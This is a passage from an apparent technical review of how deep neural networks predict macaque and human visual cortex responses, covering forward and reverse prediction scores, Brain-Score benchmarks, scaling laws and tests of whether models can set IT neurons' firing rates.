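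*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 networks with Papale and colleagues' IT recordings, using the 298 of 576 electrodes that responded reliably enough. The median ceiling, as a correlation, was 0.71 in one monkey and 0.83 in the other. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.5 with the responses of a site whose ceiling is 0.71, the model's corrected score is 0.70. It then explains about half of the variance that any model could explain (0.70² = 0.49). Some studies report the correlation and others the share of variance explained, so "0.70" and "49%" can be the same result.

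Like any comparison based on weighted sums, this score is the same for a layer and a rotated version of it. It is also unaffected by units that aren't needed to predict the neurons, so some researchers now also use reverse prediction, from neurons to units.

### The founding result

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues used this method to ask what makes a network a good model of IT. They analyzed Majaj and colleagues' recordings of V4 and IT responses to pictures of objects.

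They began with thousands of small convolutional networks of one to three layers, with random filters and 57 adjustable settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the receptive fields. They chose the settings of 2,016 networks at random, those of another 2,043 by searching for networks that were better at categorising objects, and those of 1,876 by searching for networks that were better at predicting IT. Accuracy at categorising objects correlated with the ability to predict IT, at 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among the networks from the search for accuracy. The best networks from the search for accuracy predicted IT as well as the best from the search for IT prediction, although the search for accuracy had used no neural data.

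This suggested that one could get a better model of IT just by building a network that recognised objects better. Yamins and colleagues built a larger network with four layers and 1,250 outputs, choosing its structure by how well it recognised objects in a separate set of pictures with different categories and backgrounds. On the original pictures, it recognised objects about as accurately as a classifier that used the IT responses. Yamins and colleagues then compared its predictions with those of several earlier models. The table shows the median share of explainable variance that each model accounted for.

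| Predictor | IT | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| The object's category, and nothing else | 15% | 8% |
| V1-like model (edge filters) | 16% | 11% |
| HMAX (an earlier hand-designed model of the ventral stream) | 25% | 24% |
| V2-like model (combinations of edge filters) | 26% | 34% |
| New network, layer 1 | 4% | 8% |
| New network, layer 2 | 21% | 48% |
| New network, layer 3 | 36% | 51.7% |
| New network, top layer | 48.5% | 33% |

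The top layer explained nearly twice as much of the variance in IT responses as the best earlier model. The category of each picture alone explained only 15%, so the network must have captured much more about the responses than which objects the sites preferred. The third layer was the best predictor of V4, although nobody had designed it to resemble V4 or used V4 data to choose its filters.

Yamins and colleagues also compared whole populations. For every pair of objects, they measured how differently the IT sites responded to the two, and did the same with the network's predicted responses. The two patterns of differences agreed almost as well as the noise allowed, and still agreed well when the researchers fitted the weights on half the categories and tested them on the other half. The researchers suggested that much of what the network failed to predict at single sites may not matter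 for recognition. But each comparison pools many sites, so errors at individual sites could also partly cancel out.

### Brain-Score, and the end of easy progress

In 2018 Martin Schrimpf, Jonas Kubilius and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public benchmark that scores any network on a fixed set of recordings. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes the tests it took from Brain-Score. For V4 and IT, the benchmark uses the same images and sites as Arend and colleagues' search for single units. It fits the weights on 90% of the images, tests them on the other 10%, and repeats this ten times. For V1 and V2, it uses 315 texture images and about 100 neurons from each area. Another test compares the network's mistakes in recognising objects with those of primates.

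At first the benchmark supported the 2014 finding. Across networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated with the IT score at 0.92, although the relationship was weaker among the most accurate networks. If this relationship had held, improvements in computer vision would also have produced better models of IT.

It did not hold, and very different networks now get similar scores. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains*, compared 224 networks with human brain scans and found that networks with different architectures and training objectives predicted the responses about equally well. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, explain this by showing that networks with different designs, tasks and training data learn some of the same dimensions, meaning directions along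 which a network's responses to images vary. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the human brain. If most of the similarity comes from dimensions that nearly every network learns, it is weak evidence about which network is right. But their similarity measure gives most weight to the dimensions along which responses vary most, so it could easily miss smaller differences.

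Models with similar scores can also make different predictions. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples*, compared the image-by-image predictions of models whose scores for the same V4 site were within 2% of each other, and found that agreement varied widely. Two models can score equally well by being accurate on different images. Averaging the predictions of several models improved the scores.

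### Do more accurate networks predict IT less well?

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 104 networks on three IT datasets from Brain-Score and found that the most accurate predicted IT less well than some less accurate ones. The pictures in those datasets were greyscale, and many showed rendered objects, so newer networks might have done worse only because the pictures were unlike their training photographs.

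To check this, they tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys that were shown colour photographs. Each photograph appeared many times in different positions, so a different patch of it fell on the neurons' receptive fields each time. This let the researchers map which parts of a photograph drove the neurons. The most accurate networks again predicted the neurons' responses less well than the best of the less accurate ones. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to some other objects and to things that usually accompany faces, while the best-fitting units of a very accurate network often responded to the background.

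The recordings covered thousands of image patches, but these came from only 14 photographs per monkey, and the neurons were all in face patches. One of the paper's examples also shows stagnation more than decline, since a network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet and another with 84.9% predicted the neurons equally well.

Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks to rely on the parts of each picture that people had marked as important for recognising the object. These networks predicted IT better than any of the others, without losing accuracy. Ordinary training on photographs therefore seems to lead networks to features that IT doesn't use, but a network can be highly accurate without being a poor model of IT.

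Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, report what looks like the opposite. Among networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy correlated with the IT score at 0.83 on Majaj and colleagues' recordings and 0.82 on Papale and colleagues'. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of networks. Gokce and colleagues deliberately included networks trained on very few images, some on just one per category, which have both low accuracy and low IT scores. When they restricted the comparison to networks with at least 40% accuracy and averaged over all their datasets, the correlation was still 0.67. But Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) put the start of the decline at about 70% accuracy, and a 40% cutoff doesn't isolate that range. The scores could rise up to about 70% and then level off or fall.

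### What scale does and does not improve

Networks that anyone can download differ in architecture, training data and training method all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these affects the score. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves, changing the size of the network and the number of training images separately. They fitted curves to the scores as a function of *C*, the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

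$$S_{\text{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16},\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

As computation grows, the neural score approaches 0.48 and the behavioural score approaches 1, a perfect match with primates' pattern of mistakes. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that scaling up current methods might be enough to model recognition behaviour but not the ventral stream.

The exponents make the behavioural result less encouraging than it sounds. By these formulas, halving the distance between the neural score and its limit takes about 76 times as much computation (2 to the power 1/0.16). Halving the distance between the behavioural score and a perfect match takes roughly 100,000 times as much. The behavioural score keeps rising, but very slowly, and the prediction that it will reach 1 depends on extending the curve far beyond any network in the study.

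Adding training images improved neural scores more than adding units did. Higher visual areas also gained more from scale than V1 and V2 did. Architectures whose scores differed widely before training ended up with similar scores. Standard convolutional networks scored fairly high even with random weights, so part of a trained network's score comes from its architecture. A fair test of what training adds should subtract the score of the same network before training.

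### How much of IT networks explain in 2026

Mineault (2026) writes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that networks explain about half of the variance in IT and that scores have hardly changed in ten years. Yamins and colleagues reported a similar figure, 48.5%, in 2014.

Gokce and colleagues report higher figures for Papale and colleagues' recordings. With a linear mapping (an ordinary weighted sum), the corrected correlation was 0.801, which corresponds to about 64% of the explainable variance. This is an average over V1, V4 and IT, so it doesn't contradict Mineault's estimate for IT alone. The researchers also had more than 22,000 images for fitting the weights, several times as many as in 2014.

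The number of fitting images mattered more than anything else they varied. For each dataset, they fitted the weights on larger and larger sets of images, and the score kept rising. Their curve for Papale and colleagues' recordings levels off only above 0.9. A weighted sum of a network's existing units may therefore be able to explain some of the variance that is now unexplained, if experimenters had enough recordings to find the right weights. A score from 2026 can also be higher than one from 2014 because the weights were fitted on more images, even if the network is no better.

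A more flexible mapping also raises the score. Gokce and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a small trainable module that learns which parts of the image to draw on and how to combine them. The corrected correlation rose to 0.846, or about 72% of the variance. But the more the mapping computes, the less the score can be attributed to the network. This is the main reason researchers use linear mappings even though they give lower scores.

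Training a network directly on neural recordings helped surprisingly little. One mid-sized network's average score over eight datasets, including human brain recordings, rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gains were still growing as the researchers added recordings, so larger datasets might help more.

All of these figures are for still images, and many come from one short window after the image appears. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) tests how well networks predict macaque IT responses while the monkey watches videos. Ordinary image networks, applied to the video over time, predicted a significant part of the responses from about 90 to 180 milliseconds but did much worse from about 480 to 570 milliseconds. Networks trained on video did slightly better in the late period. The window that Yamins and colleagues used, from 70 to 170 milliseconds,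 falls mostly within the early period.

### The same neurons, different pictures

A high score on test images shows that a model can predict responses to more pictures of the same kind. Ren and Bashivan tested whether models can also predict responses to a different kind of picture. They used Bashivan and colleagues' V4 recordings, which include responses to the rendered objects and the synthetic patterns. They fitted the weights for 38 networks on the naturalistic pictures only, then predicted the responses to both sets.

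Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 for the naturalistic pictures and from 0.35 to 0.61 for the synthetic ones. With the widely used network ResNet-50, 85% of the V4 sites scored above 0.6 on naturalistic pictures and none scored below 0.4. On synthetic pictures, 38% scored above 0.6 and 40% below 0.4.

Ren and Bashivan also fitted the weights on synthetic pictures, in case the network had the right features but the naturalistic pictures weren't varied enough to reveal the right weights. The new model was better at predicting responses to other synthetic pictures, but had almost no success with naturalistic ones. So the units could describe a neuron's responses to either kind of picture, but only with different weights for each. At least one set of weights, and perhaps both, must have worked because of regularities in the pictures and not because it combined features as the neuron does.

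This was a hard test because the search that produced the synthetic patterns tends to select images for which its AlexNet-based model overestimates the response. Networks with similar training may share some of AlexNet's errors, so scores on these patterns are probably lower than they would be on other unusual pictures. But the model needs to work on patterns like these to be useful for designing new images.

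The naturalistic pictures were also a weak test of which features V4 uses. For many sites, ResNet-50's first layer predicted responses to these pictures almost as well as its best layer did. Later layers were clearly better for many sites only on the synthetic pictures. With naturalistic pictures alone, Ren and Bashivan might have concluded that simple features were enough to explain these V4 neurons.

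Higher accuracy on ImageNet did not predict a smaller drop, and neither did higher accuracy on four harder image sets that included sketches, paintings and corrupted photographs. The five networks with the highest scores on the synthetic pictures were all adversarially robust, but the degree of robustness did not reliably predict the score.

The drop also shows that a fitted model's predictions can fail, which is an advantage of regression over judging resemblance by eye. In a stricter test, researchers use the model to choose a firing rate and then check whether the neuron reaches it.

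### Predicting a monkey's neurons from captions

A network can also score well without receiving the image. Researchers have found that language models can predict responses in human visual cortex from written descriptions of the pictures. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) argue for such an alignment in *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*. One possible reason is that learning language changes how people see.

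Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, tested this explanation on macaques, which have no language. They recorded from 394 sites in the IT of five monkeys and 34 sites in the V1 of a sixth while the monkeys looked at 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, they gave five existing captions written by people to 16 language models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and averaged each model's five lists. They then fitted weights to predict each site's response from these numbers, using half of the photographs, and tested the predictions on the other half. For comparison, they did the same with 13 networks that received only the photographs.

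| Average correlation with recorded responses | Image networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Macaque V1 | 0.341 | 0.107 |
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 |

The language models reached about three quarters of the image networks' correlation in macaque IT. Conwell and colleagues argue that language can't be the cause of an effect that appears in monkeys as well as in people. They suggest instead that captions and high-level visual areas both reflect the structure of the visual world, such as which objects tend to appear together.

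A language model given the description "a dog on a beach" has not detected any edges, textures or shapes, so it can't be computing the IT response from the image by the same steps as the brain. Its regression score comes from information about what is in the picture. An image network might get much of its score in the same way, whatever steps it uses to identify the contents.

The people who wrote the captions had already recognized what was in the photographs, so the language models only had to represent the result. This helps explain the models' success, but a high score still doesn't imply a shared computation.

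Captions also contain more information than category labels, which probably helps explain why they predict responses so well. In the 2014 study, categories explained less than a third as much of the IT variance as the best network did. Squaring the correlations above suggests that captions explain nearly 60% as much as image networks do. This comparison is rough because the pictures and recordings were different.

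The remaining difference between image networks and language models is evidence that IT responds to visual details that captions leave out. The language models predicted V1 neurons poorly, as expected if V1 responds to edges at particular places, which captions rarely mention. This result comes from a single monkey, but it shows that the regression is not so flexible that it can predict any neuron from any list of numbers.

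### The order of layers and areas

Comparing layers within one network provides the best evidence that regression scores reflect something about how the brain processes images. In the 2014 study, the third layer predicted V4 best and the fourth predicted IT best. Generic similarities, such as a stronger response to high-contrast pictures, could raise the scores of every layer, but they wouldn't explain why different layers best predict different areas.

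*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* tests whether the order comes only from the growing receptive fields built into convolutional networks. It compares networks with the same architecture trained on different visual tasks, and allows for differences in the scale of the input images. In most of these networks, the layer that best predicted V4 came after the one that best predicted V1. In an untrained network with the same architecture, the same layer was best for both areas, so architecture alone doesn't produce the order. Training doesn't always produce it either, since the two areas also shared a best layer in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points.

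A network can also predict the visual areas well without its layers following the same order as the areas. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on human brain scans. In a network with a single chain of layers, the early layers contributed most to predictions of the early visual areas. In a network with several parallel branches, the early layers of each branch contributed equally to predictions of early and later areas, and the network's predictions were still highly accurate. Receptive fields grew from V1 to V4 in both networks, which was the only kind of hierarchy they shared.

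## Predicting units from neurons, and one animal from another

A network with every feature that IT neurons respond to, plus a thousand features that no IT neuron responds to, would get a perfect forward score, because the regression can give the extra units a weight of zero. Reverse prediction, from neurons to units, can detect the extra features.

### Two neurons and four units

Suppose images differ in three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, which vary independently and by the same amount. One neuron's response equals *a* and another's equals *b*. A network has four units:

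$$u_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_3=\frac{a+c}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_4=c$$

Forward prediction is perfect, because *a* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 and *b* = (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/√2. In reverse, the two neurons explain all the variance of *u*₁ and *u*₂, half that of *u*₃ and none of *u*₄, for an average of 62.5%. Adding a thousand units that respond only to *c* leaves the forward score at 100% but lowers the reverse score to about 0.25%.

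Reverse prediction, by contrast, cannot detect that a network lacks something the neurons have. If a network's only unit is *u*₁, the neurons predict it exactly, even though it explains just half of each neuron's variance. A low forward score does indicate such a gap, while a low reverse score means that the network has something the neurons lack.

### The asymmetry in macaque IT

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) introduced the reverse score and applied it to macaque IT; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026. Their conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in two monkeys as they told objects apart in 1,320 images. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images showed ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against varied backgrounds. The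 monkeys had 45 two-way discriminations to perform, which is the number of pairs ten objects make. The researchers also used 300 outlines, drawings and other stylised pictures of the same objects.

Networks with good forward scores explained about 50% of the variance in IT responses, but the IT responses failed to predict many of those networks' units. When the researchers predicted one monkey's sites from the other's, the results were similar in both directions.

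Two later applications of the measure to Majaj and colleagues' recordings show how large the gap can be. AlexNet scored 0.10 when S4b1n3 (2026), Muzellec's GitHub account, added the measure to Brain-Score in *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark*. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found that 168 IT sites explained an average of 12% of the variance of units in a late layer of a ResNet-50. They chose that part of the network because Muzellec and Kar had found that it predicted IT best.

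Noise in the recordings can't explain scores this low. A unit gives the same activation every time it receives the same image, so the regression's target has no noise, but the neural responses used as predictors are noisy. The Brain-Score version therefore bases its ceiling on the reliability of the neurons, which was 0.88, close to the maximum of 1.

### Common and unique units

Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts badly "unique". In the conference abstract, they compared the best-predicted tenth of a network's units with the worst-predicted tenth, in AlexNet, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer (a network that relates patches of an image to one another instead of sliding filters across it). The best-predicted units were also better at predicting how well macaques and 80 human participants told the objects apart. Similarly,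 the neurons that another monkey's IT predicted best were also better at predicting human behaviour.

Some of this follows from how the researchers chose the units. Majaj and colleagues had already shown that weighted sums of IT responses predict human accuracy, and a unit with a high reverse score is close to such a sum. We would therefore expect these units to predict behaviour well.

Kar argues, in York University's account, that networks aren't good hypotheses for the brain if the brain can't predict them in return. But the units that neurons can't predict might be harmless. ImageNet has more than a hundred categories for dog breeds, and a network trained to name them probably needs features that a monkey does not. The network could still recognise a chair the way a monkey does, using only the units that neurons can predict. Kar's argument is therefore stronger if the network needs its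 other units to recognise the objects that monkeys recognise. One could test this by removing those units and measuring how much accuracy the network loses on the ten objects in the experiment.

### Can a few hundred sites predict thousands of units?

A sceptic might say the low reverse scores were inevitable. The electrodes sampled a few hundred sites in IT, which contains millions of neurons, whereas researchers can read every unit in a network layer, which can have tens of thousands.

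The difficulty of predicting a layer's units from neurons depends on how many independent directions the layer's activations vary in, not on the number of units itself, because each unit gets its own regression. If all the units were copies of one another, a single neuron might predict them all. Predictions from 288 sites are weighted sums of the same 288 lists of responses, so they can vary in at most 288 independent directions, whereas activations for 1,320 images can vary in up to 1,319.

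Suppose those directions are ranked by how much the activations vary along them. If the variance along the *i*th direction is proportional to 1/*i*, the top 288 directions contain 80% of the total variance. If the variance falls more slowly, as 1/√*i*, they contain only 46%. These percentages are upper limits on the variance that 288 real sites could capture, since the sites won't line up exactly with the top directions. So the objection is partly right, especially for layers whose variance is spread over many directions.

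The comparison between monkeys partly answers the concern that a few hundred sites were too few to predict anything, since one monkey's sites would then also fail to predict the other's. But the symmetry of the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because two monkeys with similar numbers of electrodes in similar places should predict each other about equally well, even if both predictions are poor.

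The more useful figure is how well one monkey's neural responses predict another's. In *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, Kar and DiCarlo (2025) compared the responses of eight macaques to the same 640 images. Weighted sums of the responses at one monkey's recording sites explained about 60% of the variance in another's, after an extrapolation to correct for the limited number of sites. A forward score of about 50% is somewhat below that figure, and a reverse score of 12% is far below it. The comparison is rough because the images differ and neither score includes the same extrapolation.

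Matched sampling makes the comparison fairer. A researcher can use one monkey's sites to predict another monkey's sites and an equal number of randomly chosen network units. The predictors, images and regression are then identical, so a shortage of predictors can't by itself explain why the units are predicted less accurately. It also helps to cut the network down to as many units as there are sites before predicting the sites from them. If the forward score then falls to the level of the reverse score, the asymmetry came from using more predictors in the forward direction.

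Even with matched samples, recordings from two monkeys can predict each other well and both miss features that neurons elsewhere in IT represent, because surgeons tend to put electrode arrays in similar parts of IT in every monkey. The recordings support the claim that a weighted sum of the recorded sites can't reproduce some parts of the networks. This is narrower than Muzellec and Kar's description of those parts as "biologically inaccessible dimensions". Researchers could test whether the reverse score keeps rising as they add sites from new parts of IT.

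Whether the monkey is performing a task seems to matter less for the reverse score. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) recorded from 155 and 109 reliable sites in two macaques while the monkeys passively viewed the 1,320 images and while they performed a discrimination task. Across 38 networks, forward scores were slightly higher for passive viewing. In the abstract, they describe reverse scores as higher too, but the test reported there shows no reliable difference (*p* = 0.577). The task lowered both scores more for responses from 170 to 200 milliseconds than for those from 70 to 100, which fits the idea that feedback within the brain changes the later responses.

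### Raising the reverse score

Several changes that improve a network's forward score worsen its reverse score. *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* gives the examples of making the network larger and training it harder on a single task. A larger network has room for more features, and some of the new features may help predict IT while many others don't.

Training on more than one goal may help in both directions. Ziaee, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct contributions of memorability and object recognition to the representational goals*, trained networks to predict how memorable people find a picture, and found that these networks had fewer units unlike IT. Muzellec and Kar also list adversarial robustness among the influences on the reverse score. Robust networks would presumably do better, since they can't depend on faint pixel patterns that are unlikely to affect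 a monkey's neurons.

Kostousov and colleagues changed the number of dimensions directly. They trained ResNet-50 networks to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph, and added a penalty to control how steeply the variance in one layer falls from its largest direction to its smallest. If the variance of the *i*th direction is proportional to *i*^(−α), a larger α concentrates the variance in fewer directions. They summarised the result as the effective dimensionality, where λᵢ is the share of variance along direction *i*:

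$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

This equals ten if ten directions share the variance equally, and approaches one if a single direction has nearly all of it. As α increased, effective dimensionality fell. In the networks with the steepest decline, IT explained 29% of the variance of the average unit, up from 12% without the penalty. They combined the two scores, *F* for forward and *R* for reverse, using a formula from Muzellec and Kar that stays close to the lower of the two:

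$$B=\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

By this measure, two-way prediction improved from about 20% to 31%.

These figures suggest that the accompanying loss in forward prediction was larger than the paper's word "modest" implies. A reverse score of 29% and a combined score of 31% imply a forward score of about 33%, down from somewhere above 40% in the original network by the same calculation. So the penalty removed some features that IT uses, along with some that it doesn't.

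Reducing the number of dimensions can also raise the reverse score without making a network more like the brain. A network whose units all copied the same IT feature would get a perfect reverse score but would be useless. Earlier measurements in visual cortex had put α at about 1, and Kostousov and colleagues found that the combined score kept improving beyond that value, so matching the brain's distribution of variance doesn't explain the improvement. They tested one architecture, one training method and one layer.

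### Turning one animal's responses into another's

A weighted sum might also fail because IT represents a feature in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Kar and DiCarlo concluded that this happens even between monkeys. They found some sites in different animals that responded almost identically, but also differences that neither one-to-one matching nor weighted sums could remove. A network cannot reasonably be required to match a monkey more exactly than another monkey does.

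In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for choosing how to compare a network with an animal. They first find the smallest set of mathematical functions that can convert one animal's responses into another's as accurately as possible, which they call the inter-animal transform class. They then use only those functions to compare the network with an animal, in both directions, because responses can be converted both ways between any two animals. A network passes if it could take the place of one of the animals.

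To see what such functions might look like, they trained copies of one network from different random starting weights and treated the copies as individual animals. Each unit adds up its inputs to a total *z* and turns the total into an output with a smooth rule that resembles a neuron's firing threshold:

$$f(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$$

Within each layer, weighted sums could convert one copy's totals into another's almost perfectly, but they did noticeably worse on the outputs. At the next layer, the totals matched well again. Thobani and colleagues call this "zippering" because the copies diverge and come back together from layer to layer.

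For example, if a unit in one copy has totals of −1, 0 and 1 for three images, and its counterpart in another copy has exactly twice those totals, their outputs are 0.31, 0.69 and 1.31 in the first copy and 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 in the other. The counterpart's output rises 1.5 times as much as the first unit's between the first and second images, and 2.3 times as much between the second and third. So no straight line fits all three pairs of outputs, although the totals differ only by a factor of two.

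The solution is to undo the output rule, apply a weighted sum with weights *A*, and apply the rule again:

$$\hat y_{\text{target}}=f\big(A\,f^{-1}(y_{\text{source}})\big)$$

This predicted the other copy's outputs much better than an ordinary weighted sum did. A far more flexible method, a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, did not do substantially better.

The researchers also checked whether each method could distinguish layers by giving high scores to the same layer in different copies and low scores to different layers. Soft matching, which pairs individual units and is one of the strictest methods, did worse than ordinary regression because it often gave low scores to the same layer in two copies. The seven-layer network was too flexible and made different layers look more alike.

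Data from real brains supported the idea less clearly. In recordings from 31 mice that had seen 118 images, an approximate version of the zippering method predicted one animal from the others better than weighted sums did. In human brain scans, it did no better than weighted sums, perhaps because each point in a scan averages so many neurons that the effect of the output rule disappears. Thobani and colleagues did not test macaques. They also compared only a handful of existing methods, so the smallest set of functions that works could be one they didn't try. The favoured axes that Khosla and colleagues found suggest a stricter version that mixes only certain groups of neurons.

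Earlier researchers had trained networks with a pressure for neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in visual cortex often do. Forward regression on human brain scans hardly distinguished these networks from ordinary ones. Adding reverse regression separated them clearly, and gave the highest scores to networks with an intermediate amount of this pressure. Making neighbours similar may also reduce the number of dimensions, which would raise the reverse score anyway, but the peak at intermediate pressure suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Thobani and colleagues say they still need to investigate how recording only some of the neurons affects the reverse direction.

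Some networks already meet the brain-to-brain standard that *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* calls for, when judged by forward regression alone. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. The best networks predicted responses in almost every visual region at least as well as other people's brains did.

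Höfling and colleagues therefore also required a network layer to have the same profile as the region it stands in for. A region's profile is how closely its responses in one person match those of every visual region in another person. These profiles were very similar from person to person, but even the highest-scoring layers often failed to reproduce them. Networks that had seemed equally good differed sharply on this test. So a layer can match its target region as well as another person's brain does and still match other regions too closely or not closely enough.

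### A small shared core

Much of what a network represents may be missing from IT, and *Universal dimensions of visual representation* and *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* both suggest that other networks mostly don't share the missing part.

Chen and Bonner used a form of reverse prediction. They split the activations of each network layer into independent directions of variation, more than 200,000 in all, and tried to predict each one from other networks and from scans of eight people's visual cortex. Most could not be predicted from either. A small number could be predicted from nearly every network, and these were also the ones best predicted from the brain scans. Hardly any directions were both specific to certain networks and shared with the brain.

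Directions with more variance are generally easier to predict, which accounts for part of the result. When Chen and Bonner controlled for variance, the correlation between how strongly a direction is shared across networks and how strongly it is shared with the brain fell from 0.61–0.68 to 0.29–0.40. Untrained networks also had directions in common, but brain responses predicted these much less well than the ones trained networks shared.

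*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* connects this to macaques. Mahner, Roth and colleagues showed 22,248 object photographs to 162 networks and measured how similar each network's late-layer activations were for every pair of photographs. They then broke each network's similarities into 50 dimensions. Every photograph has a value of zero or higher on each dimension. One dimension might have high values for animals, for example, and another for red things. To measure how universal a dimension was, they paired it with its closest counterpart in each other network, without using any counterpart twice, and averaged the agreement after correcting for chance.

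On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the 8,100 dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the same network from a different random start, its dimensions agreed at only about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of the achievable score. People who looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension could not interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. The universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by the kind of object shown.

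Networks with more universal dimensions predicted Papale and colleagues' macaque IT recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks. The more universal half of a network's dimensions also predicted IT better than the other half. This second result is more convincing because it compares dimensions within the same network. The correlation across networks may partly reflect 25 networks trained only on indoor scenes, many of them on narrow tasks such as removing noise from a picture. Those networks had unusually few universal dimensions, and if they also predicted IT badly, they would strengthen the correlation even if the relationship were weak among the other networks. Neither a network's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how universal its dimensions were.

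Similarity scores can be high even when a brain and a network share few dimensions, because the scores don't weight all dimensions equally. Take a network layer with 1,000 dimensions, where the variance of the *i*th dimension is proportional to 1/*i*, and suppose a brain shares only the ten largest. Those ten are 1% of the dimensions but account for 39% of the variance. Some common measures compare which pairs of images evoke similar responses in the brain and in the network. These measures weight each dimension by the square of its variance, so the ten shared dimensions make up 94% of the total weight. This helps explain how Chen and Bonner could discard all but a few dimensions with so little effect on a network's similarity to the brain.

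The reverse score, in contrast, counts every unit equally, so units that mostly reflect unshared dimensions pull it down.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much shared dimensions matter inside a network. Chen and Bonner found that shared dimensions tend to have high variance. Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how universal a dimension was and how much it contributed to the network's pattern of similarities. The results probably differ because Chen and Bonner kept every direction, including thousands with tiny variance, while Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per network, all of them fairly important. Among those 50, dimensions specific to one network contributed as much as universal ones, so the unshared part of a network includes some of its main dimensions as well as many minor ones.

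"Universal" here means common to the networks that researchers compared. As Chen and Bonner point out, networks trained to count red pixels would share that feature, but it would have little to do with the brain. Nearly all the networks in both studies learned from photographs, many of them from ImageNet, so they could share a feature because of the pictures people choose to take and label. The predictions of macaque IT make it unlikely that the choice of pictures explains the whole core, but they don't show which of the core's dimensions a monkey's neurons use.

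## Testing whether a model can set a neuron's firing rate

Researchers compute prediction scores, in either direction, using pictures they chose without the model. A fitted model also predicts how a neuron's firing rate would change if a picture were changed, and researchers can test this by changing the picture and recording from the neuron again. Bashivan and colleagues mostly aimed for the highest firing rate they could reach. A more demanding test is to set a series of target rates, some low and some high, and check whether the neuron's firing rate matches them.

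### Eleven versions of one photograph

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, call this test parametric control. They show a monkey natural photographs, record from sites in IT, and fit each site with an encoding model built from one layer of a network. They then use the model to make 11 versions of each of ten seed photographs, with predicted responses that rise in steps from below the response to the seed to above it. The next day they show the versions to the same monkey and correlate the predicted responses with the recorded ones.

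To make the versions, they use feature accentuation, a kind of feature visualisation that starts from a photograph instead of random noise. If *x*₀ is the seed and *t*ₖ is the target for version *k*, a simple form of the search minimises

$$\big(\hat r(x)-t_k\big)^2+\lambda\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the predicted response towards the target, and the second keeps the image close to the photograph. In the altered photograph, the features the model relies on are stronger or weaker. *Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models* applied the method to models of human brain regions and, in everyday pictures of people, traced the predicted response of face-selective regions to the people and that of scene-selective regions to the surroundings.

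Each search starts from a photograph, so the test covers images close to ordinary ones as well as extreme ones. Geirhos and colleagues object that a visualisation can engage mechanisms that natural images never do. This objection is therefore weaker for the middle steps, but it still applies to the top steps, where some target rates are far beyond the site's normal range.

### Two networks with the same prediction score

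In their first case study, Prince and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust one. They recorded how sites in the face patches of two macaques responded to 800 photographs, and fitted both models to those responses. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. The researchers then picked the five most reliable sites in each monkey and tested whether the models could be used to set their firing rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses.

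| | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

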